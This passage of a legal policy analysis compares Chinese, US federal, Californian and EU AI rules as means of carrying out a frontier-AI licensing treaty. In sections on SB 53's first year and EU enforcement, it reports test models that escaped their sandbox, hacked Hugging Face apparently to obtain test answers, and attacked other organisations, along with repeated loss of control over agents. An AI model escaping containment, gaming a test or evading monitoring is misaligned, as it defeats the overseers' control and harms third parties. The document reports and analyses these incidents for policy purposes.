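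A content test is also the wrong method for finding dangerous capabilities. It records how a service responds to an ordinary user with its keyword filter on, and counts a refusal as a pass. An evaluator has to find out what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because a thief or the developer's own staff could remove them.

Chinese officials have written about such dangers in other documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. Its drafters did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. Both versions are guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

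More specific rules followed in 2026, mostly aimed at particular products:

- In April, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on chatbots that imitate human companions. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) lists security duties from a service's deployment to its closure.
- In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which act with less supervision than a chatbot. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.
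- Also in May, the standards committee issued an ethics and safety guideline for AI applications, which appears in Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026).
- By July, the authorities had started work on a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, mentions data leaks and hallucinations among its subjects.

The trial rules on ethics review that ten ministries issued in April 2026 come closest to covering the training stage. According to Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm, reviewers are to assess whether an AI project has scientific and social value, whether its criteria for choosing training data are sound, whether the model's design is reasonable and whether people can control it. They could do this before a training run. However, under China's general system of science ethics review, an organisation's own committee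 normally does the review, so developers would often review their own projects.

The legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. It does not require developers to report training runs or test models for dangerous capabilities.

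### Chinese law against the eight questions

The widest gap is in coverage. No Chinese rule has a compute threshold, so a small company's public chatbot needs a filing, while a frontier model used only inside the company that built it does not. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they leave out developers that serve only customers abroad. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they wait for their filing at home. The Measures also do not mention publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for others to download, although several leading Chinese developers release their models this way. They do not require the owners of chip clusters to report anything either. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reported that in late 2025 the standards committee was planning guidelines on AI chips, but these concerned hardware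 security, not a register of owners.

A service filing comes after training but before launch, so the CAC first sees the model too late for a treaty that requires approval before a training run begins.

The information that companies file would be only partly useful to a treaty body. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithms work. That overlaps with the data and code a treaty might require, but companies would also have to start reporting their planned compute and an inventory of their chips.

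The CAC can in effect refuse a launch, as Sheehan observed. It has no such power over a training run, and for the reasons above it could not give itself that power.

The Measures' provisions on inspection are stronger. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with official inspections and to supply technical support and data, and Article 21 lets regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. These powers apply to services already covered by the Measures, so officials would need a further legal basis to halt a training run in a data center or to bring in foreign inspectors.

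Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. This may be a large group. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, including 60 built by academic institutions. About 45% of the 305 had completed filing. Some of the others were probably waiting in the queue, and some may never have been meant for the public. Officials read "public" broadly enough to cover some products for business customers, but an in-house research model is plainly exempt. The Measures also contain no filing duty for models that the government or the armed forces use internally.

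A new statute would have to make it lawful to pass trade secrets and state secrets to a treaty body, because officials who take part in assessments and inspections must keep them confidential and may not "unlawfully provide" them to others. China is helping to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. States signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议 听取有关草案和议案审议情况汇报 赵乐际主持* (2026) reported that in November the legislature's leaders considered a draft decision to approve the agreement. Joining the organisation would not by itself authorise the CAC to send it a company's files.

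Penalties depend mostly on other statutes. Article 21 refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law and similar acts, and the 2025 amendment raised the highest fines under that law to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but losing access to the Chinese market would hurt it far more. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree. But regulators have no public service to suspend when a laboratory trains a model only for its own use.

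## From a US federal reporting rule to California's SB 53, 2023 to 2025

US reporting requirements began with training, a stage that China's filing rules do not cover. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on planned training runs and large chip clusters. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Eight months later California adopted SB 53, the first American statute on frontier models, which mainly requires developers to publish information about the models they release.

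### Federal reports before training

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from American industry for national defense. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attackers, who held each model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model.

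The order required the department to set thresholds and keep them up to date. In the meantime, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At half its peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

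The first reports came quickly because the government already had the legal power to demand information. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also collects chemical declarations, sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. By contrast, the first American industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention came almost three years after ratification.

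In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have followed the one-off survey with quarterly notices. A company that decided in March to start a training run above 10^26 operations in August would have reported it in the notice due on 15 April, which covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, its security, the model weights and any test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days for follow-up questions. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting.

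The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The bureau had not issued a final rule by then.

### How close the rule came to a treaty declaration

The US government could have built treaty declarations from these notices with little extra work. In them, companies would have told the government what they were planning up to six months ahead, much as chemical companies send their national governments yearly forecasts.

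They would also have covered companies that own chips and only rent them out. SB 53 contains no such duty, and the later state laws do not seem to have revived it. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which would show a government where the chips are.

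The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would cover all customers, including American ones.

The federal rule would still have left gaps. Scher and colleagues would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, so the federal cluster threshold was at least 3,000 times too high for their agreement. Because companies would have reported quarterly, a run planned in late April and started in June would first have appeared in the July notice. Companies could also have started training without waiting for the bureau's questions. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose the information they collect unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. A treaty body could not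 have received the notices without such a decision or a new law.

A more serious weakness was that the duty rested on an executive order, which the next president revoked with a signature. If the United States had relied on that duty to carry out a treaty, it would have been in breach as soon as it missed a declaration. The repeal did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could bring the reports back as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

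### From SB 1047 to disclosure

California's legislature tried a stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown in place before training a covered model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from an American nonprofit, also lists annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Developers' duties would have begun before training, as a licensing treaty requires, but they would not have needed the state's permission to train.

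Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He asked for rules based on evidence of how AI's abilities were developing, and a state working group then recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, on 29 September 2025. It also covers only the largest models, so it did not meet Newsom's earlier objection, but it differed from the first bill in how much it required of their developers.

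SB 53 also lost provisions as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the state's Attorney General, and let the Attorney General update the definition of the models covered. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied.

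Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* describes the new bill as a step back from direct mandates, meant to achieve similar goals through transparency. Supporters of this approach argue, as the American Enterprise Institute does, that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a fair point about technical methods, which developers can revise without waiting for a legislature. But a disclosure law also lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

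### What SB 53 requires, from training to release

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

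If a company with $2 billion in revenue starts to train its first model of this size, it becomes a large frontier developer when the run starts, because the definition includes developers that intend to pass the threshold. It does not have to tell the state. California keeps no official list of frontier developers, whereas New York's later law requires them to register.

The company must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company deals with ten matters, including the model abilities it would treat as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. It is meant to manage catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in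 one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The act sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. A company can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

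While the company uses the model in-house, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, summaries of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The report can be a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. It does not have to include training compute, so a treaty official could not rely on it to learn the size of the training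 run. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

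SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage these risks report dangers and violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and bars their employer from retaliating or silencing them by contract. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Similar protection could help expose secret training runs under a treaty. SB 53 does not require anyone to declare training, so it would protect an employee who revealed an undeclared run only if the run involved a catastrophic danger or some other breach of the act.

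The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the act's civil penalty does not apply to them.

Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this, both of which would matter for a license. But the department can only recommend changes, so California would have to amend the law to follow a change in a treaty's threshold.

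SB 53 lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the state's Office of Emergency Services has designated it. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as California's incident reporting. A developer that chose the federal rule and broke it would also violate SB 53. Congress could therefore pass an incident-reporting law to carry out a treaty without making companies report twice. SB 53's duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports would still apply unless federal law overrode them.

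### The first year

To some extent, SB 53 made an existing practice compulsory. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The new duty did not stop companies from lowering their own standards. KQED reported in the summer of 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. SB 53 permits such changes if the company publishes and justifies them.

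In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. The number of incidents developers have reported is unknown because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

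The most important test came in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well the models, including an unreleased one, could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their isolated test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They were apparently looking for the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

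KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this because the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and because it had happened during a safety evaluation. The first reason holds for most of the incidents the act lists. The second is weaker, because the act exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The state could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, but it would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

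Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Wiener had defended the law as strong when the attack came to light. But by September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

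The same summer, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. No California authority could have ordered that pause under SB 53.

California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta had started investigating the company after the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The state does not mention SB 53 in the opening pages, but it accuses OpenAI there of misleading the public and failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles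 conduct that SB 53 prohibits. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so the state could in principle add an SB 53 violation to the case.

The complaint also suggests that the state had learned little through the reporting system. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had to use subpoenas in its investigation, and he alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigations. No court has yet examined these allegations. Even so, a national authority that had to account to treaty partners for such incidents would need a firmer right to the records.

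### The federal rule and SB 53 against the eight questions

| Question | Federal rule proposed in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training runs above 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, but not cluster owners |
| Timing | Up to six months before training | Mostly at release |
| Information required | Planned runs, security, weights, test results and clusters | Framework, basic facts and risk summaries, without compute, code or chips |
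| Power to refuse | None | None |
| Power to inspect and stop | Inspection under the Defense Production Act, but no power to stop a run | None in the act |
| Internal and government use | Covers in-house models and does not name government agencies | Requires summaries on in-house use and excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
| Sharing with a treaty body | Only if the president lifts confidentiality | No provision |
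| Penalties | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

Neither measure could have carried out a licensing duty. Under SB 53, a large developer that follows its framework and describes the risks truthfully may release a model even if its own tests found serious dangers, unless the framework rules that out. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents but has no authority to delay a release or halt a training run. A judge could still restrict OpenAI's testing under California's general laws, because Bonta's suit asks for an injunction, but the state filed that suit four months after the attack.

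SB 53 would add little to treaty declarations beyond what a treaty body could find for itself, because developers also publish on their websites most of what they tell California. The exceptions are incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the summaries on in-house use, all of which are exempt from the state's public records law. The act allows state officials to pass incident and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but does not extend this permission to the summaries. These are the state's only regular source on how developers use unreleased models, and the act requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff who need to see them.

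## The EU AI Act's notification duty and enforcement powers, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, more than a year before California's SB 53. It requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their largest models, often before training ends. In California, a developer can start a training run above 10^26 operations without telling the state. The EU's notification duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and fine companies, which it exercises through its AI Office, took effect on 2 August 2026.

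### Which models the strictest rules cover

The act's heaviest duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly frontier models plus any others with a comparable impact. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure. The article also lets the Commission decide that a model is equivalent, even if its developer used less compute. The criteria for that decision include the model's measured abilities, number of users and access to tools, according to the Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

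The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block but do not have to pass. Article 51 allows such changes only to make the threshold "reflect the state of the art", which limits the Commission's ability to follow a treaty whose thresholds change. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval from 10^22 FLOP, far below the state of the art, so the EU would probably have to amend the AI Act itself to match it.

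### When a developer must notify

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the "high impact" condition, or of learning that it will.

Because the duty also applies when a developer knows in advance that a model will pass the threshold, it can cover models still in training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the act's explanatory text, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute up front, so they can tell before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold.

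Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model for 60 days on 10,000 H100 chips, starting on 1 April. At half the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the run will use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company knows this on 1 March, so its notification is due by 15 March, more than two weeks before training starts. If the duty began only when the model crossed the threshold, around 12 April, the notification would be due by 26 April.

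The company might not accept the earlier date. The act does not define when a developer "knows", and a planned run can be cut short or cancelled. The recital refers to knowledge before training ends, not before it begins. Recitals are also not binding on their own, although authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The Commission's questions and answers, however, support an early date, since the AI Office expects talks with these providers to start early in development. A treaty that required a report before every training run would still need a firmer deadline, such as a fixed number of days before training starts.

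The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. For a model that qualifies by compute, that is mainly an estimate of the operations used in training. The provider does not have to attach the training code or data, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require.

In exceptional cases, a provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is insufficient. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, says that such arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. The process resembles a license application, but the Commission decides only how to classify the model, and the developer can keep training during the review.

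If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can still designate the model after learning of it. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model that deserves designation. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had postponed further rules on the criteria for designation.

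Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether developers are notifying on time or at all.

### The guidelines and the Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The most important part for notification is what counts as placing a model on the market, because only a provider has to notify. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, offering a model as a download, a cloud service or a paid connection counts. So does using it inside a company,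 if that use is essential to providing a product to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet the act's duties. Independent experts prepared it, and signing is voluntary, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, 2025). Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories to the code's safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of its release.

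The Code cannot change who must notify the Commission. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the Code does not cover definitions or thresholds, so Article 52 applies whether or not a company signs the Code. Signing can still help a company, because the Commission may take its commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do after a notification

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks (including those that arise during development), report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware that houses it. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used for training, and give it to the AI Office on request. SB 53's public reports can omit the training compute.

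If the Commission doubts that a provider is complying, it can start by requesting documents under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating models. The Commission can demand the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot learn which tests its model faces. The Commission may appoint outside experts after checking their security and their links to AI companies.

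Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider take steps to comply with basic duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

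Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), said that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the limit of its power. The wording of Article 93 contradicts his first claim. His second is closer to the truth, because the article provides for requests, which are backed by the threat of a fine.

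Article 5 of the procedural regulation goes further by letting the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the act and that there is a risk of serious damage. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a power to refuse. However, a developer could challenge this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under clauses of the AI Act that let it settle procedures, and a court might hold that a power to block a product belongs in the act itself.

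### The first four months of enforcement

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the act in July 2026, did not change the notification system, and the consolidated text marks no change to Articles 51 or 52. The Omnibus mainly delayed separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the changes, states that nothing already in force was rolled back. The original act gives older models more time. Full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

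The AI Office had a small staff when it gained its powers. Of its 140 employees, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing.

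The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. MLex reported that more than 30 companies worldwide received them. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the scientific panel in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

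That question arose because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies by the end of July. In September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described such a warning in connection with specific incidents as new.

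Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the office also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the office asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

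Some news reports in October described an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not publicly fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers.

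Unlike California, the Commission had a direct right to the companies' records, but it still learned of the incidents after they happened. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, identified a related weakness in that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much compute a developer used. A treaty partner would want the EU to have this ability before relying on its declarations.

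### Does the act reach a model still in testing?

The incidents also exposed a dispute about the act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read strictly, these clauses would put unreleased models outside the act, including those that attacked Hugging Face.

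The Commission reads them less strictly. In its questions and answers, it says that some duties, such as notification and the reduction of systemic risk, apply during development if the provider intends to place the model on the market. A good argument for this reading is that a duty to notify when a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold would be of little use if every model still in training were exempt.

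If a company never intends to release a model, the Commission would have to argue that internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market. It told MLex that this might be so, and that it would judge each case separately. Recital 97 gives the argument some support, because its exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models that a provider builds into its own system and puts into service. But the act applies to the EU market, so a developer that uses a model only in its San Francisco offices would have a strong argument that the act does not cover that use.

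Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not provide enough legal certainty. He said the act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to the first ruling on the exemption's scope, but a court case may take years. A law implementing a treaty would do better to explicitly name internal training and testing.

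### The AI Act against the eight questions

The act is strongest on penalties and information. A fine of 3% of turnover grows with the company, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission can obtain the compute figures, the code and the weights, although it has to request most of them after the notification. The act does not give it an inventory of chips.

The AI Act's timing is better than that of China's filing rules or SB 53, because the notice can arrive before training begins. The exact date depends on when the developer "knows", and the training run may be well advanced by then.

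The act covers less than it appears to, because its duties depend on where a model is marketed. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American company that sells in Germany must therefore notify the Commission of a training run in Texas, while a company in Germany that trains a model solely for customers in Asia may not have to notify anyone. A treaty would usually make each state responsible for training on its own territory instead.

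The act's link to the EU market also weakens when anyone can download a model. CEPS (2026), a comment published by a Brussels think tank, argues that enforcement against the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that requiring a representative in the EU helps little once copies of the weights spread. The act also puts no duty on anyone simply for owning a chip cluster.

The Commission can inspect a model more thoroughly than any authority in California, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no general right to enter a data center and no express power to stop a training run. A recall removes a model from customers but does not shut down the developer's internal copy.

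Article 2(3) of the act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The clause refers to systems rather than models, so a lawyer could argue that the act still covers a general-purpose model sold to a defence ministry. That argument would not extend to a model that an army trained for itself, because the model would never be placed on the market. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

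Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators' countries. The clause does not mention international organisations, so the AI Office could not safely rely on it to forward a company's notification to a treaty body. A treaty concluded by the EU could give this permission, because it would rank above ordinary EU legislation, but it would have to say clearly what officials may share.

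The act has no approval step, so a developer that has notified the Commission, assessed the risks and secured its model can train and release it without waiting for an answer. Even the interim order requires a suspected breach, whereas a license could be refused without one.

### Who could join a treaty: the Union, its members or both

In late 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. If this led to a treaty, who signed it for Europe would depend mostly on what it covered.

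Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the Union the exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Court of Justice established this principle in 1971, in a case about road transport. It is meant to stop a member state from promising other countries something that conflicts with those common rules.

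The AI Act is a set of such common rules. Its main legal basis is Article 114, the power to harmonise the internal market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, also rests on that article. A treaty duty to declare or license commercial models would overlap heavily with the act, so France or Germany probably could not accept it independently of the EU. The Council, where the member governments sit, would authorise the Commission to negotiate and would then conclude the treaty, in most such cases with the European Parliament's consent.

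The Union itself set a precedent in September 2024 by signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to national security, so it avoided the area where the Union's powers are weakest.

The Union might not be able to join a licensing treaty alone, because Miotti's draft covers military as well as civilian AI, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The Union could not, for example, promise on its own to open a French defence laboratory to inspectors. The usual solution is a mixed agreement, which the Union and all its members join, each for the matters within its powers. This is slow, because every member must ratify by its own procedure. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed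 in 2016, still lacked some national ratifications eight years after most of it had provisionally taken effect. To move faster, governments could put the civilian and military duties into separate treaties.

Whether the EU could join an AI treaty would also depend on the treaty's membership rules. Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an AI treaty copied that rule, the member states would have to ratify on the Union's behalf, even for duties that only the Union has the power to accept. Nuclear safeguards offer a better model. Euratom, the EU's sister organisation for nuclear energy, and its non-nuclear-weapon member states are all parties to the 1973 safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and sends its own inspectors.

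An AI treaty could divide the work in a similar way. The AI Office already receives notifications and could turn them into declarations once the law allowed it to share them. The Union could pass laws creating licenses and a chip register for the commercial market. National governments would handle their armed forces and most criminal penalties, and inspectors would need help from national police if a company refused to let them in.

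Other parties would want to know whom to hold responsible for a missing declaration. Mixed treaties often address this by requiring the Union to state which subjects fall within its powers. Without such a statement, a member state that had ratified the treaty could not excuse the failure by arguing that the Union was responsible, since the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its internal law as a defence.

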